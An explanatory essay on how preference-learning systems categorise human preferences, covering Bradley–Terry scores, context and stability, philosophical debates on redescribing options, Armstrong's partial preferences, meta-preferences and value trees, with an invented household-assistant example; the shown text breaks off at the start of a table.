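# Sorting human preferences into categories for machine learning: levels, stability, context and domains

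## What a preference is, and why a learning system needs categories of them

Preference learning is machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make and the comparisons they report. Recommender systems for films and shopping use it, and so do chatbot developers, who show people two answers to the same question, record which one they like better, and train the chatbot on the results. The data are always choices or answers rather than the preferences themselves, so someone has to decide which of them count as evidence about the same preference. For example, they have to decide whether a person's choice of soup on Tuesday is evidence about what that person will want for dinner on Friday, or about how they like to spend money.

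A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another in some context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y, and comparative because it always involves two things, unlike calling one thing good. An option is anything the person can choose, under a stated description, so the same plate of fish may rank differently as "fish" and as "the most expensive dish on the menu". The context is everything else that is true when the person chooses, including the time, the place, the company, how tired or hungry she is, and what other options are available. The encyclopedia's example is a dinner guest who politely declines dessert when only one apple is left in the basket but takes the apple when there is an orange beside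 it, though she likes apples equally in both cases.

A ranking puts a whole set of options in order, with ties where the person is indifferent. A utility function assigns each option a number, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. In the basic version, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as scores of 100, 5 and 1.

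Stated preferences are the rankings people report when asked. Revealed preferences are the rankings an observer infers from people's choices. Idealised preferences, roughly as the philosopher Richard Arneson defined them, are the rankings a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The three can easily differ. Someone may say she prefers cooking to ordering in, yet order in most Fridays, and she might reach a third view if she calmly thought it over with her bank statement in front of her.

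Machine learning works mostly with stated and revealed preferences, and inferring preferences from behaviour is less reliable than it looks. *Whose Preferences?*, in the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, gives the example of two academics who review papers. One writes 800 words and the other 400, but the difference may come from a light teaching load rather than from how thorough either would like to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement, and a log of choices does not show which of these it records.

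### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a paper by Ernst Zermelo in 1929, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put on a formal footing in 1952. Every option i gets a score u, and the chance that a person picks i over j depends on the difference between the two scores:

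$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Suppose soup has a score of 2 and curry a score of 1. The difference is 1, e to the power of −1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose soup about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. The model treats the other 27% of choices as noise, which is variation from causes such as slips and inattention, not from the context or a change in what the person wants. To fit the model, software searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

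For twenty dinners, Bradley–Terry needs only 19 numbers, whereas a table with a separate probability for each pair would need 190. It also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If soup scores 1 higher than curry and curry scores 1 higher than pizza, soup should beat pizza 88% of the time.

A reward model, usually a neural network, is trained to compute a score r(x, y) from a context x and an option y, so that it can score options that were never in the data. For a chatbot, x is the user's prompt and y is a possible reply. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert says this one score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and the interface the labeller used.

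### What a single score assumes

One number per option can describe a person's preferences exactly only if she has a single ranking that is complete, transitive, stable and independent of context. Tan and colleagues object that this kind of reward learning treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". There is evidence against each of the first three properties, which concern one person alone.

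Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. The usual way of collecting data hides exceptions to this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that labellers generally have to choose and cannot answer that the options are incomparable. A button for ties would be of limited help, because a tie records that the options are equal. Tan and colleagues describe cases where neither option is better but the two are not equal, such as the choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

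Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states an exact version of this condition for Bradley–Terry as a test. Scores that fit exactly exist if and only if the logarithms of the odds for each comparison sum to zero around every loop of options. With such scores, the sums are zero because each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so every score in a loop is added once and subtracted once. Real data often fail this test. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites violations in games, animal dominance and human judgement, the last going back to Amos Tversky's 1969 work. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), violations occur because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

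Passing the loop test doesn't show that the scores measure what someone wants. A person who always picks the familiar format will produce consistent data, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that the fitted score then reflects the habit.

The assumption that preferences are stable came from the optimisation methods used to learn them. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert traces these methods to control theory, where an action in a given state earns a fixed return. Human preferences, however, drift, possibly even while a labeller works through a long batch of examples.

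Independence from context is the hardest of the four to define because it covers two assumptions. The first is that the odds of choosing j over k stay the same when a third option is added. According to the course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, this cuts the model from M! parameters for M options (120 when M is 5) to M. The polite dinner guest's choices violate this assumption. The second is that the hour, the place and the person's state make no difference. I think a reward model only partly avoids this assumption. Its score takes the context x as an input, but x contains only what the designer chose to record, and a chatbot prompt does not normally record that the reader is tired.

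The software still produces scores when any of these failures occurs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no scores fit the data, training moves towards the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons people were asked to make, and the output contains no sign of the problem.

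### What categories are for

A category groups choices or preferences that a system should treat together, such as everything to do with food or every choice that reflects a liking for cheap things. Categories are mainly useful for applying what a system learned from one choice to another. A bare list of comparisons is poor at this. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explain why with the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The two differ in class size, focus on the liberal arts and alphabetical order. People know at once which differences to ignore. A standard Bradley–Terry model does not include this knowledge, so it treats every difference in its input as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

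Their remedy is to have a language model write reasons for and against sampled options, condense those reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions (such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films), and learn each person's preferences only along those dimensions. In two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this method predicted choices not used in training better than a model restricted to random directions. Participants could also see and correct what the system had inferred about them. These corrections could raise accuracy further, and participants endorsed the result more consistently.

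In the same data, the named dimensions captured roughly 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot replies. A low figure isn't necessarily a problem, because most differences between two films don't affect anyone's choice. Still, the drop suggests that the right categories are harder to name when the options are open-ended text.

Good categories also let a system ask fewer questions. In *TidyBot* (2023), an early example, a language model turned a handful of one person's examples into general tidying rules for a household robot, which put away 85% of objects correctly in real test scenes. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) stores a preference about brightness instead of a setting for one lamp, so the user doesn't have to teach it again for a new lamp. The proactive assistant in *After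 Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first learns a common structure of preferences from simulated users, then needs only light feedback from each real user.

Categories also help a system handle conflicts between preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect such as cost or beauty, from the total preference a person has after considering everything. If someone prefers one option for its cost and another for its taste, a system that records these preferences separately can detect the conflict and ask about it. A single combined score hides the conflict, because strong opposing preferences that nearly balance look the same as indifference.

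People can also read categories, but they can't read the weights of a neural network. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of recorded preferences into written principles that a reader can check for bias. If a category is bad, though, the system will spread a mistake as efficiently as it would a correct lesson.

### Four observations from a household assistant

In an invented example, a software assistant helps one person, Ruth, with meals, spending and evenings. It suggests dinners, orders groceries, books tickets and taxis, and learns from what she accepts. After some months, its log contains the following.

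- From Monday to Thursday Ruth picks lentil soup over a delivered curry. On Fridays she picks the curry, and this has happened nearly every week.
- On ordinary weeknights, with two dinners to choose from, she picks stew over an omelette, an omelette over grilled fish, and grilled fish over stew, each about three times in four.
- Until March she drank coffee after dinner. Since then she has had mint tea, at the same hour and in the same kitchen.
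- She walks for twenty minutes to save £3 on groceries, and pays £12 for a taxi to save twenty minutes on the way to a concert.

This example is simpler than real cases, but not by much. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) quotes one participant who wanted a robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends, and another who was happy for it to fold the laundry unless they were standing at the closet.

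In a Bradley–Terry model, odds of three to one for stew over omelette, and again for omelette over fish, imply odds of nine to one for stew over fish, or 90%. In the log, Ruth chooses stew over fish only 25% of the time. If the assistant has seen each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three dinners the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair, although Ruth leans clearly one way in each. Her reasons would explain the pattern, since stew leaves enough for lunch, an omelette takes ten minutes, and she likes the taste of fish best. Each choice is then a case of a wider preference for thrift, speed or flavour. That leaves open which preferences fall under which, and how the assistant could find out from choices alone.

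The curry and the tea look alike in the log, since in both cases Ruth reversed an earlier choice. But the taste for curry depends on the context and comes back every Friday, while the move to tea looks like a preference change, a shift in what she wants with the context held fixed (though it may be seasonal, which nobody could know by April). One common remedy is to let old evidence fade. *AdaHome* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant that multiplies the weight of each past interaction by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its age, so that an occasional deviation has little effect and a lasting change gradually outweighs the older evidence. Fading alone would suit the tea but do badly on curry, because when Friday arrives the four most recent dinners all count as evidence for soup. So the assistant has to work out which preferences last and which only seem to have disappeared.

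A domain is a set of choices that a system treats as one group because the preferences in it seem consistent with one another. The walk and the taxi raise the question of where one domain ends. If money and time share a single scale, £3 is worth more to Ruth than twenty minutes, and twenty minutes are worth more than £12, which can't be true if she would rather have £12 than £3. Treating groceries and evenings out as separate domains, each with its own price for an hour, removes the contradiction, but then the assistant can't use what it learns about her thrift in one domain to predict her choices in the other. The split may also be a mistake, since a concert starts at a fixed time and a grocery shop doesn't. If Ruth took the taxi because she was running late, the two choices can stay in one domain, and the contradiction arose because the assistant didn't record the deadline.

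## Deciding what counts as one preference

Before a system can sort preferences, its designer has to choose how to describe the options it compares. Suppose someone drinks coffee at breakfast and tea in the evening. If the options are "coffee" and "tea", her preference depends on the context. If the options are "morning coffee", "morning tea", "evening coffee" and "evening tea", the same habits fit a single ranking, in which she prefers morning coffee to morning tea and evening tea to evening coffee. That ranking is stationary, meaning that it stays the same over time and across the contexts under consideration.

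Any fact about the context can be added to the description of an option in this way. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a consumer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in very warm weather and soup over salad in the cold. This is a reversal only if the descriptions of the dishes leave out the weather. The economist Marek Hudík goes further in *When x Becomes x′*. No two choices happen at the same moment, so one can always ask whether today's coffee is the same option as yesterday's. He argues that the answer depends on how the person choosing sees the situation, so no description of a choice is fully objective. Whether a preference is stationary or context-dependent depends on how someone has defined the options.

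### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) used a version of the polite dinner guest to argue against the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In his version, the guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple but takes an apple when it holds two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}.

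This breaks a rule economists call Chernoff's condition. If a person picks x and rejects y from a small menu, adding more options must not lead her to pick y. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count it among the weakest consistency conditions in the field, so a theory that drops it can place few constraints on choice. Yet nobody who knows the guest's reason would call her irrational. Sen concluded that consistency can't be judged without considering something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

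The usual reply is to describe the options again, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general procedure for doing so. They pair each option with the menu it came from, so "apple from a basket of one" and "apple from a basket of two" start out as separate entries. They then treat two entries for the same thing as interchangeable if they don't differ in any feature that matters to the chooser's criterion. Here the criterion is whether the fruit is the last of its kind. An apple from a basket of two and an apple from a basket of five become one option, and a lone apple becomes another:

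$$\text{apple with others left} \succ \text{nothing} \succ \text{last apple}$$

(The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to".) The guest follows this ranking whatever is in the basket. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that Sen's argument still holds despite the repair, because anyone who applies the procedure has to know that the guest cares about manners before deciding which baskets are alike.

Some reversals look like the guest's but have a different cause. In an example that Bhattacharyya and colleagues take from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner can have steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then remembers that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. He wanted steak all along if the kitchen was good, and he infers from the snails that it is. His criterion doesn't refer to the menu, whereas the guest's can't be stated without mentioning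 what else is in the basket. We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether information alone would change the choice. If the diner had known in advance that the restaurant was good, he would have ordered steak from the short menu, but no news about the apple would make it polite for the guest to take the last one. A system that stores "steak when snails are available" as one of the diner's tastes would be recording a belief as a preference.

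### Maurice's holidays

Redescription can also remove cycles. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, John Broome (1993) describes a man called Maurice choosing between pairs of holidays. Maurice chooses home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountains frighten him, and the Alps over home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the Alps, because that choice seems cultured to him. His three preferences therefore form a cycle.

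The loop disappears if "home" is really two options:

$$\text{home, Alps not refused} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{Alps} \succ \text{home, Alps refused}$$

Ruth's dinners also formed a loop, with stew over omelette, omelette over fish and fish over stew, but her case seems different. It is more like an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours are equally attractive. The boxes stay the same throughout, and only the feature that decides each comparison changes. In the same way, stew doesn't become a different dinner when the alternative is fish. The assistant could remove the loop by storing "stew instead of fish" and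 "stew instead of an omelette" as separate options, but it would learn nothing about stew by doing so.

Broome's worry is that this trick works on every loop. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates it with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Splitting Fiat in two gives him a perfectly orderly ranking:

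$$\text{Fiat against Renault} \succ \text{Renault} \succ \text{Volkswagen} \succ \text{Fiat against Volkswagen}$$

If every difference between options may enter their descriptions, no set of choices, among cars or anything else, can be inconsistent, and transitivity forbids nothing. Broome uses this argument against moderate Humeanism, a view named after David Hume, on which no single preference is irrational and reason only rules out combinations that conflict. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument as showing that a moderate Humean has no way to stop options from being split ever more finely, and so ends up allowing any preferences at all.

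The same thing happens to the loop test for Bradley–Terry scores. Once Fiat is counted as two options, Herb's three comparisons form an open chain, so there is no loop to check and the scores fit exactly. A system that labeled every option with its date and menu could fit any log of choices this way, but it couldn't predict the next choice, because that choice would involve options that weren't in the log.

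### Broome's remedy and what it costs

Under Broome's principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice's two versions of staying at home differ in how good they are, so he may rank them differently. Broome also gives a version that keeps the detailed descriptions but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that have no such difference. Software following the principle would merge the records of two such outcomes, while software following the indifference requirement would keep both records and give them the same score.

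Either way, someone has to decide which preferences are rational before looking at the choices. Filipović shows how hard that is by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose he would spend his evenings at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down the Alps. To know whether this feeling makes staying home a different outcome, one has to know whether it changes how good staying home is. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may reasonably care about the feeling, which was the original question. If the feeling counts, it's unclear why Herb's hatred of Fiat shouldn't. If it doesn't, Maurice has little reason to obey a rule that requires him to ignore something he minds.

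Designers of machine learning systems make this judgement when they choose a data format, usually without saying so. A designer who thought the day of the week was no reason to want curry might record dinners without the day. Ruth would then appear to contradict herself every Friday, and nobody could find the cause in the log.

Other philosophers have tried to leave the decision to the chooser. In James Dreier's 1996 test, Maurice imagines a choice he could never actually face, between going to the Alps and staying home without that being cowardly. If he would choose home, his preferences count as consistent. Filipović objects that Herb could pass a test like this too, since he may well prefer "Fiat against Renault" to Volkswagen. Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail it, such as an imagined Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing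 and loves Rome even more, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. She would choose skiing over home in any case, so she fails the test.

Mamou thinks that decision theory applies only after the description includes everything relevant to the person, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović replies that Volkswagen's presence is very relevant to Herb, so relevance alone rules out almost nothing. He instead recommends coarse descriptions, in which an option is something a person can be offered, and can end up with, whatever the alternatives were. These descriptions may still include history, since $100 that someone stole differs from $100 that someone received as a gift. They would not include what Maurice turned down, so Filipović accepts that reasonable people sometimes choose in loops.

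His best argument for this is that a dealer could charge Maurice a small fee to swap the Alps for Rome, another to swap Rome for home, and a third to swap home for the Alps, leaving Maurice where he began with less money. Maurice's orderly ranking of four options doesn't protect him, because the dealer can sell him the same holidays however he describes them. But Filipović cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who broke the axioms of rationality. The review found no evidence that anyone had exploited them in this way.

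A system that learns preferences can check whether a distinction helps predict Herb's next choice without settling whether he is rational. If Herb reliably avoids Fiat whenever Volkswagen is on the list, a model that forecasts his trades should include that pattern. An adviser that buys shares for him should instead point out the pattern and ask whether he wants to keep it, because he has said that he only wants a high return. Two descriptions of the same choices can both be right if they serve different purposes, but the designer then needs to track which one each component uses.

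### Whole outcomes and "other things equal"

So far the options have excluded one another, but everyday preferences are often between things a person could have together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that having both would be better than having only the cat. If she already has a dog, she may mean that having only the dog would be better than having both. The label "prefers dogs to cats" covers all these cases and doesn't determine what the system should do in any of them.

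One way to make such statements exact is to derive them from preferences between whole outcomes. To say that p is at least as good as q, one first needs a rule f that picks out which pairs of outcomes the statement is about. The statement is true if the p-outcome is at least as good as the q-outcome in every one of those pairs:

$$p \succcurlyeq q \iff A \succcurlyeq B \text{ for every pair } (A, B) \text{ in } f(p, q)$$

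"Other things equal" is one choice of f. It selects pairs of outcomes that match in everything except p and q. Suppose the assistant describes Ruth's evenings by dish (soup or curry), day (weeknight or Friday) and price (cheap or expensive). There are eight possible evenings and 28 pairs of them, but only four pairs differ in dish alone. "Soup over curry, other things equal" is a claim about those four pairs. It is false of Ruth, because she prefers curry in the two Friday pairs. "On weeknights, soup over curry, other things equal" covers the other two pairs and is true of both.

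Such statements are short and easy to check with the person, but they leave a lot out. From "soup over curry" and "cheap over expensive", each with other things equal, the assistant can't tell whether Ruth would choose an expensive soup over a cheap curry. Ranking all eight evenings would answer that, but a realistic list of features has far too many combinations to rank. The encyclopedia mentions a compromise: compare alternatives that cover only the aspects someone is actually considering, not those she might have considered. This still depends on how the alternatives are described, because whoever applies the phrase "other things equal" has to decide what the other things are.

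The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2024) argues in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that preferences about features come first. She says that people usually begin a hard choice by asking what counts for and against each option, and form a preference between whole options only near the end. That final preference is a summary, and it can be wrong by the person's own standards. Someone might prefer an option that they consider worse in one respect and better in none. If Thoma is right, a log of choices between whole options contains summaries, some of them mistaken, and a system should try to learn the attitudes to single features behind them.

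### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how an AI system could work out what humans value, starts from the comparisons people make in their heads, which he calls partial preferences. Someone might think that one painting is better than another, that a remark was embarrassing, or that one charity deserves money more than another. Each comparison takes place inside a mental model, a simplified picture of the world with only a few variables. A person gossiping about four friends might have variables for who is sleeping with whom and who knows about it, but none for the weather. The partial preference is a judgement that one set of states in this model is better than another. If the gossiper values honesty, she may judge it worse for a friend to believe something false about the other three.

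Armstrong writes the judgement as a function J that takes two sets of states and returns a number. The sign of the number gives the direction of the preference and its size gives the strength, which he admits is difficult to define. J is partial, because people never consider most pairs of states. It is also antisymmetric, so if one set is better than another by some amount, the other is worse by the same amount. A separate mapping connects the states in the model to the real situations they stand for.

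People hold few of these models in mind at any moment, so something has to bring them up. Armstrong uses the one-step hypothetical, an intervention such as a friend's question or an email that leads someone to picture a situation and judge it. The person doesn't need to answer aloud. The intervention has to be short and the first of its kind in the period under study, perhaps a week, so that it brings out the person's reaction without changing it. Some hypotheticals raise issues the person has never considered, such as what rights a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have. Nobody could ask a real person every possible question, so Armstrong expects an AI system to estimate most of the answers.

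His main example is the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could go in to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all of them die. A simple partial preference would settle the question at once, for instance that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life. An equally simple preference would settle it the other way, because millions have worshipped the relic and saving it is therefore well worth ten lives.

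Armstrong's imagined answer combines several considerations. He doubts that the relic is genuine but values it as a medieval object, and thinks of the millions who might enjoy it in future. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as roughly one certain death, notes that firefighters accept such risks and are probably young, and warns himself against favouring the status quo. He decides against the rescue, but adds that a lower risk or a more valuable relic would change his mind. Armstrong sees this verdict as a collection of partial preferences rather than a single one, because no single model produced it. The way of reasoning that connects them also expresses a preference about what to consider and what to ignore. A labeller who recorded only "prefers not to save the relic" would lose the parts that could help predict his answer to the next case.

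Some conditional preferences depend on facts about the world, such as wanting to believe a claim if there are strong arguments for it. Others depend on circumstances and past experience, such as preferring apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or wanting oranges only after a week of apples. One-step hypotheticals can get these wrong, because a person who wants apples today may mistakenly expect to want them tomorrow and say so when asked. Armstrong sees this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. He adds that a single moment could in principle be enough if the person also has a meta-preference (a preference about her own preferences) for following her tastes as they vary. One commenter thought that such meta-preferences were essential and the most likely place to find real inconsistency.

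Another reader observed that someone who ranks apples over oranges today and oranges over apples tomorrow seems to violate antisymmetry. Adding the date to the states fixes this, but the reader worried that if people so easily overlook a relevant property in a toy example, an AI system built on the scheme would overlook others. He also doubted that the mind contains preferences, rather than patterns of action that observers later call preferences. Another asked whether hypothetical questions reveal preferences or create them, since a person might answer at random and then defend the answer. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects different phrasings to produce contradictory answers, more often on unfamiliar topics, and thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

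The most concrete objection was about how finely to divide the world. Armstrong had proposed turning each chain of preferences into evenly spaced numbers centred on zero, as a step towards combining them. A chain of four worlds from A up to D gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three from X up to Z gets −2, 0 and 2, so D scores higher than Z. A commenter then added two copies of X, each very slightly worse than X and differing from it only in the position of a single atom. The second chain now has five members scored from −4 to 4, so Z scores higher than D, although nothing important to the person has changed. Armstrong answered that such tiny differences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight, which works if someone can tell in advance which differences are tiny.

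Armstrong's approach improves on Broome's in one respect, because it takes the variables from the person's own mental model, so a designer doesn't have to decide whether cowardice is a proper reason for going to the Alps. But it doesn't solve the problem with Herb, whose mental model of the stock market includes his feelings about Volkswagen. It also depends on guessing which model someone was using, which a record of choices seldom shows.

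### How fine a description to use

A sensible working rule is to start with a coarse description of something the person could be offered again, such as a dish and its price, and to add a distinction only if the person recognises it as a reason and it improves predictions of choices other than those that suggested it. It also helps to state the distinction as a property that other options could share. A system can test "last of its kind" on pears and biscuits as well as apples, whereas "Fiat against Volkswagen" applies to only one pair of shares. This doesn't rule out every invented distinction, since Filipović points out that Herb could always come up with some general theory about Italian and German cars, but such a theory would still have to fit his later choices among other Italian and German shares.

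For Ruth, "Friday" passes easily, because she would presumably agree that Fridays are different, and the distinction predicts what she will choose the following Friday. "Stew instead of fish" does less well. It would predict her choices on that one pair, but she would give the taste of the fish as her reason, and that can also apply to other dinners.

A description is too fine if no option repeats. Suppose Ruth chooses between soup and curry five nights a week for twenty weeks. She picks soup from Monday to Thursday and curry every Friday. If each option is labeled with its date, the log contains 200 options, each occurring once, and no choice is evidence about any other. If each option is labeled only "weeknight" or "Friday", there are four options, and the log has 80 comparisons of one pair and 20 of the other.

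If the description is too coarse, the same description gets opposite answers. Without the day, the log shows Ruth choosing soup over curry 80 times in 100. A Bradley–Terry model will treat the other 20 choices as noise and predict soup with 80% confidence on a Friday, when she always has curry. Slips and inattention also produce some opposite answers, so it matters where they fall. If the 20 curries were random, about four would fall on Fridays, so when all 20 do, the description leaves out something that affects her choice.

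Each sign can also be used to check the other. Because Ruth switched from coffee to mint tea in March, she gives opposite answers under the description "after dinner". Adding "before March" or "after March" would make the answers agree, but no future evening will fall before that March, so the assistant would be making her answers consistent by creating options that she can no longer choose.

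## Arranging preferences into overarching and sub-preferences

Once a system can describe options well enough, it can arrange the preferences among them. An overarching preference explains, includes or takes priority over more specific ones, and a sub-preference falls under it. Ruth's choice of stew, for example, might fall under a wider preference for thrift. But "falls under" has at least four meanings, and a system can't predict much from the arrangement without identifying which one applies.

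### Four meanings of "falls under"

A preference may fall under another as a means to an end. For example, someone may want a gym pass because she wants to be fit and believes the gym will help. One test is whether she would still want the pass if she were sure of being just as fit without it. If she wouldn't, the pass is only a means, and her preference for it depends on a belief that could be false.

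A preference may also be a specific case of a more general one, as liking Bach is of liking music. This applies when getting the specific thing already counts as getting the general thing, as listening to Bach counts as listening to music. Wanting a gym pass in order to get fit doesn't qualify, because having the pass doesn't by itself make someone fit.

In other cases one preference takes priority over another. A traveller who puts safety first and comfort second picks the safer option whenever two options differ in safety, and considers comfort only to break ties. If s stands for safety and c for comfort, her rule is:

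$$(s_1, c_1) \succ (s_2, c_2) \iff s_1 > s_2, \text{ or } s_1 = s_2 \text{ and } c_1 > c_2$$

If no amount of extra comfort could make up for a slight loss of safety, safety has strict priority over comfort. Otherwise, safety just has more weight. Strict priority is probably rare in daily life, since almost everyone accepts some risk to travel.

Designers can build it into a machine, though. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, give the example of a cleaning robot that must pick up every small object from the floor. The order is a soft constraint, which the user would like the robot to respect but can do without. Their system treats all of a user's soft constraints, or sub-preferences, as equally important. The researchers note that these can conflict. If every cupboard starts out open, a user who wants the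 robot to touch as few doors as possible and also wants the cupboards closed can't have both.

The fourth relation holds when one preference is about another. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Her wish is a meta-preference, and the craving falls under it because the wish is about the craving. We can identify a meta-preference by checking whether the person wants a change in her own wants. Wanting cheaper cigarettes is an ordinary preference because it concerns their price.

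### Frankfurt's two addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of meta-preferences in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug.

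Frankfurt compares two addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he should act on. Both take the drug, so logs of what they take could be identical. To tell them apart, a system would have to ask them, or look for choices that affect later choices, such as signing up for treatment.

Meta-preferences can be mundane. Lecture notes from MIT mention Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. This is both a meta-preference and a means to an end, so two of the relations can hold at once.

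The same notes raise the problem that a hypnotist could implant a second-order desire, and it would be odd to call someone free because her will matched it. A third-order desire could endorse the second-order one, but the hypnotist could implant that too. Frankfurt replies that people identify with some of their desires. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt's interest shifted over twenty-five years from the relation between levels as a criterion of freedom to an ideal of psychic health, in which a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes. For a preference learner, the level of a preference shows only what the preference is about, not whether it should take priority over lower-level ones.

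It is often unclear from everyday language which level a preference belongs to. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, treats values, morals and preferences as the same thing at the first level, since each ranks one state of the world or course of action above another. People distinguish them at the meta level, where they see values as fundamental and tied to their identity, and preferences as more personal and contingent. If Ruth calls thrift one of her values and curry just something she likes, she is also saying that thrift, unlike curry, matters to who she is.

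### What goes wrong in a mixed tree

Suppose the assistant puts "health" at the top of a tree and places four things under it:

- a gym pass, which is a means to health
- sleeping well, which is part of being healthy
- tasty food, because Ruth puts health first and taste second
- late-night chocolate, because she wishes, for the sake of her health, that she didn't crave it

Ruth then sees her doctor and decides that health matters more than she had thought. If the software treats every link the same way, it raises the weight of all four items, and the assistant starts to offer her richer dinners and more chocolate. The software also makes the reverse mistake, counting each chocolate purchase as evidence that she cares about her health.

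Chains that mix different kinds of links can cause subtler errors. Bach falls under music, and Ruth may listen to music to relax, but it doesn't follow that Bach relaxes her, since a complicated fugue might keep her awake. A chain of only general-to-specific links is safe at any length. For example, a Bach cantata is a piece by Bach and therefore music.

The relations also differ in what happens when someone gets what she wants. If Ruth gets fit by cycling to work, she may no longer need the gym, but hearing plenty of jazz won't stop her liking Bach. A system can avoid these mistakes by labelling each link with its kind. The labels take very little storage, though finding out the kind may take several questions.

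### Building a value tree

A value tree lists what someone wants from a decision, with broad objectives at the top and narrower ones beneath. It comes from decision analysis, a field that helps people make hard choices by breaking them into parts. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) laid the groundwork for analyzing choices in which someone's objectives conflict.

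In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney advises people to work out what they care about before looking at the alternatives. He asks them to write each concern as a verb and an object, such as "avoid pollution of the aquifer", and then to separate fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve fundamental ones. In his example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents help achieve the fundamental objectives of saving lives and protecting the environment, and also keep the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and raises revenue.

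To find these links, an analyst asks the person a few simple questions. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four from a textbook by Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly. They fit together as follows, in slightly shortened form:

| Relation | Question that leads up | Question that leads down |
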